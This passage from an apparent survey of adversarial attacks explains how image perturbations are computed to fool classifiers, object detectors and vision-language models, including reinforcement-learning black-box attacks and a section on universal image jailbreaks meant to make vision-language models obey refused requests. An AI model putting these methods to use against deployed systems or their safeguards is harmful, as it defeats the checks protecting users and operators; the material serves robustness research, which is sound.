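| JPEG compression | 97 | 68 | 82 |
| DiffPure, 25 steps | 72 | 20 | 56 |
| DiffPure, 75 steps | 7 | 6 | 8 |

Mild JPEG compression did almost nothing to stop the attack on two of the three models. Purification worked much better and, with 75 steps, nearly stopped it. These figures probably overstate the protection purification gives, because M-Attack-V2, unlike PGDTransfer, did not compute its perturbations through a purifier. Purification can also remove details that a user wants described, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that with 75 steps it comes close to regenerating the image.

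### Images meant to control behaviour

Success at making models misdescribe images does not carry over to every kind of image attack. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) studied universal images, each meant to make a model comply with many different requests it should refuse. In tests on more than 40 open vision-language models, they found that these images always worked on the models used to compute them but hardly ever on others. Computing an image on eight models at once did not help, and neither did choosing a target with the same image encoder or the same language model.

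Transfer improved only between nearly identical models, such as checkpoints from the same training run. Transfer became strong when the attack used several models closely related to the target as proxies, but an attacker rarely has such models when the target is commercial.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) offers an explanation based on internal representations. Suppose one network computes its output as w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the image and w is a list of weights. A second network gives the same output for every image, but its representation is rotated by a matrix Q and its weights are rotated to match. Any change to the pixels therefore has the same effect on both outputs. But adding a vector r directly to the internal representation changes the first output by w · r and the second by w · (Qr). If the rotation is random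 and the representation has H dimensions, the best such vector for the first network has, on average, about √(2/(πH)) times as much effect on the second (1.2% for 4,096 dimensions), and is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way.

Images can have this problem because of the connector, a small network in many vision-language models that converts the image encoder's output into input for the language model. Gupta and colleagues compared different models' representations just after the connector and found no two models with similar ones. When they bypassed the connector and optimised its output directly, the attacks did transfer to other models. Schaeffer and colleagues had also found no transfer between two models built from the same parts, one with its connector trained in one stage and the other in two.

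Matching another picture's embedding avoids much of this difficulty. In the example with two networks, if the perturbed dog photograph and the cake picture have the same representation in the first network, they also match in the second, whatever the rotation. The attacker doesn't need to know how the target represents cake, because the target's connector and language model have already learned to turn that representation into words about cake. An attacker who wants to override refusals has no ordinary picture to match, so the image's effect may depend on details of one model's connector.

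This link between the two results is an inference, since Gupta and colleagues did not test M-Attack. The example also has limits, because an image that controls behaviour consists of pixels too and would transfer perfectly between two networks that compute the same function. Real models only compute similar functions, and they are probably more alike in how they process what a picture shows than in how an unusual input affects their language model.

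Another possible reason, suggested by Schaeffer and colleagues, is that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. An image that worked on eight models took about as many steps to compute as one that worked on a single model, so even eight models may have constrained the image too little. M-Attack's random crops and limited budget rule out some solutions that depend on one proxy's quirks.

The two lines of research also differ in their tasks. M-Attack computes a new perturbation for each pair of pictures, the user asks only for a description, and a loose resemblance counts as success. Schaeffer and colleagues needed one image to change the answers to many requests. They acknowledge that optimising the images differently might have improved transfer, so their results show that such transfer is hard to achieve but don't rule it out.

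## Reinforcement learning that searches for the pixels of one image

M-Attack and its successor compute their perturbations entirely on proxies. An attacker who can query the target many times needs no proxy, and can use reinforcement learning to decide what to try next. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, presents RIBA, an attack that does this separately for each image. The attacker is assumed to see the probability the target assigns to every label, but not its weights or gradients.

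### One image, one decision

Reinforcement learning usually deals with sequences of decisions, as in chess, where each move changes the position for the next one. Krone and colleagues reduce the attack to a single decision. The state is the image x, the action is a complete perturbation δ, and the episode ends after the action. If the attempt fails, the agent tries again on the same original image, so it never has to plan ahead.

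The program applies the perturbation as

x′ = clip(x + ε · tanh(δ), 0, 1)

Tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, so no colour value can move by more than ε, however large δ becomes. Because this budget is built into the action, the attack doesn't need PGD's projection step. Clipping keeps the result within the valid colour range.

The reward compares the most likely wrong label with the correct one:

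R = log(highest probability of a wrong label) − log(probability of the correct label)

Suppose the target gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 and the most probable wrong label 0.2. The reward is log 0.2 − log 0.7 = −1.25. If another perturbation changes these probabilities to 0.45 and 0.40, the reward rises to −0.12. A reward above zero means that a wrong label is more probable than the correct one, and the attack stops at the first such perturbation.

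The logarithms matter most when the target is very confident. Suppose a perturbation raises the best wrong label's probability from 0.0005 to 0.001, while the correct label's stays near 0.999. The difference between the probabilities changes by about 0.001, but the difference between their logarithms changes by about 0.7, so the agent gets a clear signal long before the label changes.

Classifiers usually turn raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. RIBA's reward is the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities, so the total cancels out and leaves the gap between two raw scores. Krone and colleagues tested RIBA with and without the logarithms on 200 CIFAR-10 images, repeating the experiment three times. It needed 107 queries on average with them and 579 without. Springer and colleagues also found that a loss based on raw scores helped their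 transfer attacks.

### Learning more from each query

RIBA adapts soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with two learning parts. The actor proposes perturbations and the critic predicts their rewards. The actor is usually a neural network that reads the state, but here the state never changes. RIBA's actor is therefore just two lists of numbers, a mean μ and a spread σ for each colour value. It proposes

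δ = μ + σ · ξ

where ξ is fresh random noise from a normal distribution. The critic is a small network that takes a perturbation and predicts its reward. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 colour values, it has a single hidden layer of six units and about 18,000 weights.

The attack keeps every perturbation it has tried, together with its reward, in a replay buffer. It begins by trying five random perturbations and then repeats these steps:

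1. The actor proposes a perturbation, and the attack queries the target with it. If the label changes, the attack ends.
2. The attack adds the perturbation and its reward to the buffer.
3. It adjusts the critic 40 times to bring its predictions closer to the rewards in the buffer.
4. It adjusts the actor 120 times to raise the reward that the critic predicts.

With Q for the critic and π for the actor's distribution, the two objectives are

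critic: minimise the average of (Q(δ) − R)² over the buffer

actor: maximise E_ξ [ Q(μ + σξ) − α · log π(μ + σξ) ]

The second term in the actor's objective rewards varied perturbations so that the actor doesn't settle on one kind too soon. The weight α is adjusted automatically during the attack.

Only the first step uses a query. The attacker can backpropagate through the critic but not the target, so the other updates run on the attacker's computer. The critic is in effect a tiny proxy. Dong and colleagues found that training a proxy to mimic a target takes many queries. The critic avoids many of these because it only has to predict how the target responds to changes in one image.

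The actor's objective also resembles EOT because it averages over random noise instead of relying on one perturbation. However, RIBA averages the critic's predictions rather than a real model's loss, and it learns how much noise to add.

Krone and colleagues call these repeated updates the main reason their attack needs so few queries. Their tests measure only part of the benefit, because the smallest number of actor updates they report is 20 per query. Raising that number to 120 reduced the average attack from 120 queries to 107, and raising it to 160 gave 108. They attribute the lack of further improvement to training the actor on increasingly outdated information. In the same tests, the setting that controls how varied the actor's proposals are made a larger difference. RIBA needed 306 queries with the usual setting for soft actor-critic, which makes the proposals less varied as the number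 of colour values grows. RIBA uses a lot of computation to save queries, with about 17,000 small updates in an average attack of 107 queries.

The attacker can also send several proposals at once, because none of them depends on the result of another. Sending eight at a time reduced the average number of rounds from 107 to 24, and sending 64 at a time reduced it to 13. The total number of images sent rose to about 190 with batches of eight and about 830 with batches of 64, so batching costs more if the service charges for each image.

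### Comparison with Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts with random vertical stripes, then repeatedly changes the perturbation inside a randomly placed square and keeps the change if it brings the target closer to an error. It uses no gradients or learning, yet *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) calls it very powerful and says it needs only a few dozen queries.

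Krone and colleagues compared the two attacks on 9,498 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255 and 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of about 13/255. Each attack could use up to 10,000 queries per image. The query counts below include only successful attacks.

| | ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | ViT (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, success (%) | 100 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
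| RIBA, success (%) | 100 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Square Attack, median queries | 67 | 31 | 102 |
| RIBA, median queries | 50 | 66 | 79 |
| Square Attack, average queries | 147 | 221 | 204 |
| RIBA, average queries | 107 | 239 | 311 |

RIBA's clearest win is on CIFAR-10, but that test favours it somewhat because Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings on the ResNet-18 used in the test and ran Square Attack with its published settings. They used almost the same RIBA settings on ImageNet, where the results are mixed. To limit the computation on ImageNet, RIBA works out a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit the image. For Inception-v3, it repeats the perturbation to fill 64 by 64 pixels before enlarging it.

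Square Attack needs less than half as many queries as RIBA on a typical image for Inception-v3, probably because of the stripes it starts with. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to them. In their own tests, the stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half the images, so the median attack took one query. The stripes seem less effective on vision transformers, and RIBA has the lower median query count on ViT.

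However, RIBA averages 107 more queries than Square Attack on ViT. RIBA succeeded on one more image, but that image would add only about 10 queries to the average even if it took all 10,000. A minority of images must therefore have needed far more queries with RIBA than with Square Attack.

This complicates Krone and colleagues' conclusion from Inception-v3 that RIBA is better on difficult images. For the hardest 5% of images, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack 2,779, but these averages leave out failures. RIBA failed on about eight images and Square Attack on about four. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries would raise both averages above 3,300 and could erase RIBA's advantage.

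They also attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using 100 images and a budget of 8/255. RIBA succeeded on 18%, the same as white-box PGD with 10,000 steps, while FGSM succeeded on 13%. The standard error is about four percentage points, so RIBA and PGD match only roughly. The result still suggests that the network is hard to fool in general, because an attack that doesn't use gradients should do better than PGD against a model that only hides them. The test did not include Square Attack, so it can't show whether learning helps against robust models.

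### Choosing one block after another

Earlier attacks used reinforcement learning in its more usual form, making several decisions in a row. In *Deep Q learning for fooling neural networks*, Kulkarni (2018) divided each image into small blocks and trained an agent to choose which block to brighten next. The state combined the current image with the target's probabilities. The agent could make up to 15 changes. It received 10 points if the label changed, lost 1 if it ran out of attempts, and lost 0.1 for every change it made.

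The agent learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. A correct estimate satisfies

Q(s, a) = r + 0.9 · (highest Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′)

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The factor 0.9 makes later rewards worth less. Success on the third change is worth −0.1 − 0.09 + 8.1, or about 7.9 points at the start, while success on the fifteenth is worth only about 1.5. The agent therefore learns to prefer blocks that lead to an early success.

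Kulkarni trained the agent on 5,000 test images and ran it on the remaining 5,000, so it is a precursor to both RIBA and the reusable agents in the next section. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it succeeded on 91.3% of images when each change raised the pixels by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing blocks at random succeeded on 4.4%. On CIFAR-10, with changes of 0.1, the learned policy reached 43.9% and the random one 10.9%. The agent also turned a 1 into a 7 by brightening blocks to the left of the stroke.

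Random choice is a weak baseline because it doesn't use the target's outputs. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) made a better comparison by testing its agents against Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a random search that uses those outputs to guide its next attempts. Both methods placed the same visible patches on a single image, with textures typical of the label the attacker wants. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, both succeeded on nearly every image and covered about the same area, but the agents needed 1,137 queries on average and the sampling method 3,523. In targeted attacks, the agents needed 8,643 queries and the sampling method 14,345.

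Learning therefore saved queries, but both methods succeeded because the textures were effective. When Yang and colleagues used single-colour patches instead, both did poorly at targeted attacks. A plain patch can hide part of the picture, but it adds little evidence for any particular label.

### Remembering the best image and starting again

RFPAR, the Remember and Forget Pixel Attack, changes scattered pixels instead of placing patches. In *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks*, Song, Ko and Jung (2024) first tried choosing pixels one after another, as Kulkarni's agent chooses blocks, but found that this made training unstable. Ten pixel changes produce the same final image in any of about 3.6 million orders, but the discounted reward depends on the order, so the agent receives different rewards for the same image.

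Their solution was to choose a few pixels at once and end the episode there. A neural network looks at the image and outputs normal distributions for the position and colour of each pixel. The attack samples from these distributions and sets each colour channel of the chosen pixels to either zero or its maximum. For a classifier, the reward is the drop in the correct label's probability, plus 1 if the label changes. The update, called REINFORCE, adjusts the network's weights θ in the direction

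reward · ∇_θ log π(action | image)

which makes a choice more likely in proportion to its reward. Unlike RIBA, RFPAR has no critic that can improve the policy between queries.

The attack alternates between a Remember process and a Forget process. The Remember process keeps trying small sets of pixels and stores the image with the highest reward. When the best reward has not improved for a while, the Forget process resets the policy and clears the memory. The next round starts from the stored image, so the pixel changes accumulate. In a test on six networks, storing the best image raised success considerably, but resetting the policy helped only when the attack also kept the best image.

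Song, Ko and Jung compared RFPAR with Pixle, which rearranges pixels by random search, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs per network:

| | Success (%) | Colour values changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50, Pixle | 89.1 | 538 | 663 |
| ResNeXt-50, RFPAR | 95.3 | 138 | 442 |
| ViT, Pixle | 51.4 | 286 | 728 |
| ViT, RFPAR | 64.1 | 211 | 613 |

Doubling the maximum number of iterations raised RFPAR's success on ViT to 83.4%, with 995 queries and 352 changed values. This is still only about 0.2% of the values in a 224 by 224 colour image, but each change can be as large as the colour range allows, and some of the altered pixels are visible. RIBA can change every pixel but only slightly, so its figures are not comparable with these.

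Adversarial training reduced RFPAR's success but did not stop it. The attack fooled an adversarially trained vision transformer on 46.3% of images and an adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 on 57.4%. Song, Ko and Jung suggest combining such training with a limit of about 400 queries for convolutional networks. Many attacks might still succeed, because that limit is close to the average number of queries.

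### Making objects disappear

Song, Ko and Jung also used RFPAR on object detectors, which locate and label the objects in an image. Here the reward adds up the drops in confidence for all detected objects, plus one point for each object removed. An object counts as removed when the detector's confidence in it falls to 0.5 or below.

With the largest number of pixels per round tested, RFPAR removed 91% of the objects detected by YOLOv8, using 1,254 queries on average, and 83% of those detected by DDQ, a transformer-based detector, using 1,528. Mean average precision, which scores both finding the right objects and placing them accurately, fell from 0.398 to 0.111 for YOLOv8 and from 0.376 to 0.054 for DDQ. In the RFPAR paper's comparison with GARSDC, an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm, both attacks lowered the score by 0.29 on YOLO, but RFPAR needed 1,270 queries and GARSDC 2,691.

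In street scenes from one Argoverse video, with images of 1,920 by 1,200 pixels, RFPAR removed 94% of the objects but lowered mean average precision by only 0.05. Song, Ko and Jung suggest that most of the removed objects belonged to a few crowded categories, and the average gives every category equal weight. The 0.5 confidence threshold may also contribute, because mean average precision normally takes low-confidence detections into account. An object whose confidence falls from 0.6 to 0.4 counts as removed but can still add to the score.

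RFPAR works less well on semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) found that RFPAR wastes queries on a few regions that are easy to disrupt, and adapted it for attackers who receive only labels. SegPAR rewards the agent for the net increase in wrongly labeled pixels in each round, because counting every changed label can mislead the agent. If a new perturbation makes 100 pixels wrong but returns 60 others to their original label, the net increase is 40, but counting every change would give 160.

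SegPAR also searches separately within the area of each category, such as road or car. On the Cityscapes street scenes, it reduced DeepLabv3's accuracy score from 0.798 to 0.101 by changing 3.33% of pixels. The score measures how much the predicted and true areas overlap, averaged over categories. The adapted RFPAR changed 4.51% of pixels but reduced the score only to 0.176.

### When the target returns only a label

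RIBA's reward needs probabilities, which many services don't show. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, had already developed a one-step attack that uses labels alone. Their attack, DBAR, treats the image as the state and the perturbation as the action, and samples perturbations from a normal distribution, as RIBA does. Its reward is

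+1 / ‖δ‖∞ if the label changes, and −1 / ‖δ‖∞ if it does not

A successful perturbation with a largest change of 0.04 receives a reward of 25, and one half that size receives 50. A failed perturbation receives -50 at 0.02 but only -2 at 0.5. The reward therefore encourages larger perturbations while the attack is failing and smaller ones once it succeeds. But if every early attempt fails, the agent learns little about which direction to try. DBAR had this difficulty with one of its eight combinations of network and dataset.

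*RLGPA* (Zhou, He et al., 2026) avoids it by starting with an image that already fools the target. The attack restores groups of changed colour values to the original and keeps each restoration if the target still gives the wrong answer. Restoring large groups saves queries early in the search but later tends to undo the attack. A deep Q-network chooses among seven combinations of group size and restoration rule. Its state describes the progress of the search, such as the number of queries left, and contains no pixels.

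In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 that changed no more than 1% of colour values, RLGPA succeeded on 61% of images, compared with 25% for SparseEvo, which uses evolutionary search. RLGPA became significantly worse when the researchers hid or shuffled the state, which is good evidence that the network had learned to use it. The network can also keep its weights from one image to the next, so the attack can partly reuse a policy rather than start each search afresh.

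### Little evidence of transfer between models

Krone and colleagues did not test transferability, so RIBA's success rates apply only to the model it queried. The same is true of Kulkarni's results and of those for RFPAR. Song, Ko and Jung tested RFPAR on many networks, but ran a new search against each one.

Yang and colleagues tested transfer with patches they computed using gradients on VGG-19, not with the patches their agents placed. The gradient-based patches reduced VGG-19's accuracy to 0.2% but left four other networks at 56% to 65%. The textures in their own attack also came from VGG-19 and worked against the same four networks, but the agents queried each network to decide where to put the patches, so that success doesn't measure whether finished images transfer between networks.

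Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested finished perturbations made against ResNet-20 on VGG-11, and then did the reverse. They ran the same test with Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, two other attacks that use only labels.

| Success on the second network (%) | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | DBAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 to VGG-11 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 to ResNet-20 | 10 | 10 | 36 |
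| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 to VGG-11 | 14 | 14 | 24 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 to ResNet-20 | 14 | 9 | 45 |

DBAR transferred best in all four cases. This may be because the other attacks keep shrinking a perturbation until it barely fools the target, while DBAR looks for a distribution whose samples usually succeed. A typical DBAR sample may therefore have more room for error on a new model.

The test doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself improves transfer. Huang, Zhou and colleagues don't report the average size of the perturbations, and DBAR's may simply have been larger within the limit of 10/255. They didn't try random noise of the same size. The networks correctly classified only 61% and 66% of unperturbed CIFAR-100 images, so some of the apparent successes may be images that the second network would have got wrong anyway. The comparison included no attack designed for transfer, such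 as MI-FGSM. DBAR still failed on more than half the images in every case.

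## Reinforcement-learning agents that reuse what they learn

Krone and colleagues' attack, RIBA, trains a new policy from scratch for each image and discards it once the label changes. That seems wasteful for an attacker who has thousands of images to perturb against the same target. *Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) trained a single policy on many images and then used it on new images without further training.

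In the March 2025 version of the paper, the target is a ResNet-50 that classifies 95.67% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. Domico and colleagues split the 10,000 test images in half, trained the agent on one half and kept the other for testing.

### State and action

Each episode is an attack on one image, and it ends when the target makes a mistake or the agent runs out of steps. The state at step t is

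sₜ = (xₜ, y, Z(xₜ))

where xₜ is the current image, y is its correct label and Z(xₜ) is the list of the target's scores for all ten labels. The agent never sees the target's weights or gradients, but it does need a service that returns scores.

RIBA proposes a complete perturbation in one decision. This agent builds one up gradually, by choosing N colour values at each step and an amount δ to add to each:

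aₜ = ((i₁, δ₁), …, (i_N, δ_N)), with every |δⱼ| ≤ θ

In the main experiments, N is 3 and θ is 0.01, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Each step therefore changes three of the image's 3,072 colour values by at most 2.6 levels out of 255 and uses one query.

Such small moves help explain why the attack takes hundreds of queries. In one version, the perturbed images are an average Euclidean distance of 0.37 from the originals. Reaching that distance would take about 456 steps if each step changed three new values by the full amount, and fewer if the agent changed the same values repeatedly.

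### Two rewards

Both versions of the attack measure progress by how far the correct label's score is ahead of the best wrong one:

f(x, y) = max( Z(x)_y − highest score of a wrong label, 0 )

This gap is zero once the target makes a mistake.

The first version, RL Max Loss, has a fixed budget. The perturbation may have a straight-line length of at most 0.5, the same as moving every colour value by 2.3 levels. After each action, the program scales the perturbation back to this limit if necessary, queries the target, and keeps the change only if it narrows the gap. The reward is

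R = f(xₜ, y) − f(xₜ₊₁, y)

The second version, RL Min Norm, has no fixed limit but charges the agent for distance:

R = c · [ f(xₜ, y) − f(xₜ₊₁, y) ] + [ ‖xₜ − x₀‖₂ − ‖xₜ₊₁ − x₀‖₂ ]

Here x₀ is the original image, and c sets how much the gap matters compared with the distance. In the main experiments, c is 1. If an action narrows the gap by 0.05 and moves the image 0.01 farther from the original, the reward is 0.04 and the program keeps the change. If the gap narrows by only 0.005 for the same increase in distance, the reward is −0.005 and the program undoes the change.

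In a successful Max Loss attack, the rewards add up to the initial gap, regardless of how many steps the agent takes. Only the discount factor of 0.99 per step favors attacks with fewer steps, by making a reward 100 steps away worth 37% of an immediate one.

### How the agent learns

Domico and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Alongside the policy network, PPO trains a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come. The advantage A of an action is how much better things turned out than this prediction. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely by maximising the average of

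min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − κ, 1 + κ) · A )

where ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clipping removes the incentive for large jumps. With κ at 0.1, the value at the start of training, an action that worked well gains nothing from having its probability raised by more than a tenth in one update. Since the same network weights serve every image, a lesson from one attack can affect the next.

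After 5,000 training episodes, Domico and colleagues compared trained policies with untrained ones, which act at random:

| | Success, untrained (%) | Success, trained (%) | Median queries, untrained | Median queries, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL Max Loss | 59.1 | 75.0 | 1,001 | 554 |
| RL Min Norm | 60.7 | 86.6 | 961 | 608 |

The untrained agent is a stronger baseline than the random policy in Kulkarni's experiments, because the program uses the target's outputs to reject even random changes that don't help. Learning adds 16 to 26 points to this baseline. Some of Min Norm's improvement probably comes from larger perturbations, since its average distance grew to 0.48 during training while Max Loss's stayed at about 0.37.

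The paper's headline figures are a 19.4% rise in success and a 53.2% fall in median queries during training, but its other figures suggest a smaller fall in queries. Averaged over both versions, success rose from 65.6% in the first 100 episodes to 82.2% in the last 100, and median queries fell from 1,279 to 831, or 35%.

The policies worked about as well on unseen images as on the half of the images used for training. Max Loss succeeded on 75% of both training and unseen images, with medians of 549 and 515 queries. Min Norm succeeded on 87% of training images and 85% of unseen ones, with medians of 594 and 647 queries. None of the differences was statistically significant. The agent had evidently not just memorised its training images, although the unseen ones came from the same collection and showed the same ten kinds of object.

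### Comparison with Square Attack

Domico and colleagues also ran Square Attack, which learns nothing from one image to the next, and limited the straight-line (L2) distance between the original and altered images to 0.4 or 0.45. That is about a quarter of the distance allowed by the 8/255 per-pixel limit in Krone and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, which is probably the main reason Square Attack needs so many more queries in Domico and colleagues' test.

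| | Success (%) | Median queries | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, first 100 episodes | 65.6 | 1,279 | 0.361 |
| Agents, last 100 episodes | 82.2 | 831 | 0.411 |
| Square Attack | 69.1 | 784 | 0.425 |

The agents start out worse than Square Attack and end 13.1 points ahead, but they still need slightly more queries.

The budgets favour the agents. Max Loss could go up to 0.5, and Min Norm had no fixed limit. Square Attack's average distance is exactly halfway between its two budgets, so it seems to use its whole budget on every image. The agents stop as soon as the target makes a mistake, so they can change easy images less and hard ones more while keeping a similar average. A comparison with Square Attack at a budget of 0.5 would have been fairer and would probably have shown a smaller lead for the agents.

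### RLAB: choosing how many patches to change

Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent a much simpler decision. Their attack, RLAB, divides the image into patches of 2 by 2 pixels, measures how strongly noise in each patch affects the probability of the correct label, and ranks the patches by this sensitivity. The agent chooses only a number n. The program then adds noise to the n + 1 most promising patches and removes it from n patches where it helps the attack least. Removing noise lets the attack undo earlier choices that turned out badly.

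Sarkar and colleagues trained the agent on 80% of the ImageNet validation images and tested it on images from the rest. Its attacks on ResNet-50 always succeeded and took 169 queries on average, compared with 401 for Square Attack. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) extended RLAB to blur, brightness changes and targeted attacks. They report an average of 180 queries for targeted attacks on Inception-v3, compared with 1,112 for Square Attack.

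These counts appear to leave out the patch tests, which make up most of the work. An ImageNet picture 224 pixels wide has 12,544 such patches, and RLAB tests them again at every step. The 2025 paper says this test takes little computing time because a graphics processor can run it in parallel. That is reasonable when the target runs on the attacker's own computer. But if each patch requires its own run of the target, an attack of 169 steps sends about 2.1 million altered images, so RLAB would need far more queries than Square Attack against an online service.

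### QTRL: changing a compressed code

*Query-Efficient Two-Phase Reinforcement Learning Framework for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2025) introduces QTRL, whose agent edits a compressed version of the image rather than changing pixels directly. An autoencoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers. Each action raises or lowers one number by a fixed amount, or leaves it unchanged, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the list back into an image.

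QTRL trains in two phases. The first rewards the agent for making a wrong label more probable, with a bonus for success. The second also rewards structural similarity to the original image, on a scale where 1 means identical. In both phases, the program keeps a pool of images on which the agent has failed and trains the agent on them again. In the second phase, the pool also includes images for which the attack succeeded but the result looked too different from the original.

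On CIFAR-10, QTRL succeeded on 99.5% of images for ResNet-32 and 99.7% for VGG-19, using an average of 4.65 and 4.25 queries. Another comparison in the same paper gives 99.1% with 4.70 queries and 99.3% with 6.03. Structural similarity averaged 0.77 and 0.74, so the pictures changed noticeably.

Some of this success may come from the autoencoder. Rebuilding an image from a short code loses detail, which alone could make a classifier err. The QTRL paper shows examples of rebuilt images but doesn't report how often the target models misclassify them before the agent acts, so it is hard to tell how much the agent contributes.

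### What carries over, and to what

"Transfer" can mean that a trained policy works on new images. Domico and colleagues tested this, and it did.

Transfer can also mean that a policy trained against one target model works against another, which the attacker can still query. Domico and colleagues list different target models in one of their research questions, but their experiments target only one ResNet-50. The policy may have learned general strategies, such as which parts of an object to change, or weaknesses specific to that network.

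Finally, the attacker may have no further access to the target, as in the transfer attacks of earlier sections. Domico and colleagues' agent can't run without that access, because it needs the target's scores at every step, both to choose an action and to decide whether to keep the change. An attacker could run it against a proxy and send the resulting images to the target, but the paper doesn't test whether those images would fool it.

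The QTRL paper did test finished images in this way. It reports that more than 98% of the images made against ResNet-32 also fooled VGG-19, and vice versa. These rates are far higher than the transfer rates DBAR achieved between two similar networks. Such transfer would be remarkable if the agent's changes caused it, but damage from the autoencoder would affect both networks alike and could produce the same result.

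### When training pays off

Query counts for a trained agent usually leave out the queries used in training. The QTRL paper gives a formula for the number of images at which training starts to pay for itself:

N* = C_train / ( C_query · (Q_baseline − Q_agent) )

C_train is the cost of training, C_query is the cost of one query, and the two Qs are the numbers of queries per image without and with a trained agent. The paper doesn't calculate N* for its own experiments.

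*Adversarial Agents* gives enough figures for a rough estimate of training effort, measured only in queries. If the number of queries per image falls steadily from the untrained median to the trained one over the 5,000 training episodes, Max Loss averages about 778 queries per episode, or 3.89 million in total, and Min Norm uses 3.92 million.

| | Baseline queries | Trained agent | Saved per image | Images to break even |
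|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Loss against its untrained version | 1,001 | 554 | 447 | 8,700 |
| Min Norm against its untrained version | 961 | 608 | 353 | 11,100 |
| Max Loss against Square Attack | 784 | 554 | 230 | 16,900 |
| Min Norm against Square Attack | 784 | 608 | 176 | 22,300 |

These numbers probably overstate the agent's efficiency. They are based on medians for successful attacks, which leave out failed attacks that use every available step and are more common early in training. If the agent actually needs 831 queries, as in its last training episodes, it never matches Square Attack's query efficiency. It might still be worth training for its higher success rate.

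The calculation also assumes that the attacker has no use for the training images. If the attacker wanted to perturb those images anyway, training would produce useful results from the start. With the other assumptions unchanged, both versions would catch up with Square Attack after about 5,000 images.

A similar estimate for RLAB counts each step as one query. RLAB trains on 40,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, so one pass at 169 queries per image takes about 6.8 million queries. The trained agent uses 232 fewer queries per image than Square Attack, so it would save as many queries as that pass used after attacking about 29,000 images. This number would be higher if the untrained agent needed more than 169 queries per image.

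An attacker who sends millions of training queries also risks being noticed, and the training may be useless if the company replaces its model before the break-even point. Domico and colleagues suggest that an attacker could spread the queries over time or train the agent on a proxy. Training on a proxy would require no queries to the target, but it would help only if the policy also works against a model it was not trained on, which their experiments did not test.

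## How these attacks compare with the alternatives

In their February 2026 benchmark, the source of the earlier comparison of FGSM and I-FGSM, Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under one protocol. It is the broadest test so far of whether averaging over transformations and reinforcement learning outperform other ways of making perturbations transfer.

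### Six kinds of transfer attack

Wang and colleagues sort the attacks by what they change:

- Gradient attacks change how the attacker computes or accumulates the gradient, for example with momentum.
- Input-transformation attacks alter the image before computing the gradient. This is where the EOT-style methods belong.
- Objective attacks replace the cross-entropy loss, usually with one that disturbs the proxy's internal features.
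- Proxy-related attacks retrain the proxy or change how gradients flow back through it.
- Ensemble attacks use several proxies.
- Generation attacks train a network that produces perturbations for new images.

Most of the attacks used a ResNet-50 as the proxy. They ran for ten steps on each of 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and built on MI-FGSM unless they replaced its update rule. The targets were three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences: an adversarially trained network, a classifier smoothed with random noise, and three systems that clean the image first (HGD, NRP and DiffPure).

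The table gives the method with the highest overall average in each category. The group averages are calculated from the results for individual models, excluding the proxy.

| Attack success rate (%) | Convolutional networks | Transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformation: OPS | 98.7 | 94.8 | 82.0 |
| Proxy-related: DRA | 96.5 | 82.0 | 82.3 |
| Gradient: MEF | 93.6 | 81.6 | 60.3 |
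| Generation: LTP | 99.0 | 78.9 | 52.7 |
| Ensemble: MBA | used as proxies | 71.0 | 56.6 |
| Objective: BFA | 90.4 | 73.5 | 52.3 |
| MI-FGSM, for comparison | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |

OPS, which averages over random transformations and noise, is well ahead on transformers. Against the defences, it is level overall with DRA, which fine-tunes the proxy so that its gradients better reflect what real pictures of each category look like. DRA does better against the adversarially trained network (70.8% against 60.9%) and the smoothed network (85.7% against 69.4%), but OPS does better against the three cleaning systems.

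The success rates on defences can overstate an attack's effect, because they count every wrong answer. I-FGSM hardly transfers, but its success rate against the adversarially trained network is 39.7%. The network probably gets most of those images wrong without an attack, so OPS may add only about 21 points.

Input transformations also do well as a group. Their median overall average is 67.8%, compared with 44.7% for gradient attacks, and they make up four of the top ten attacks. But OPS is an outlier, and the next-best input transformation, Learning to Transform, averages 76.4%, slightly below MEF's 77.5%.

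### Averaging under other names

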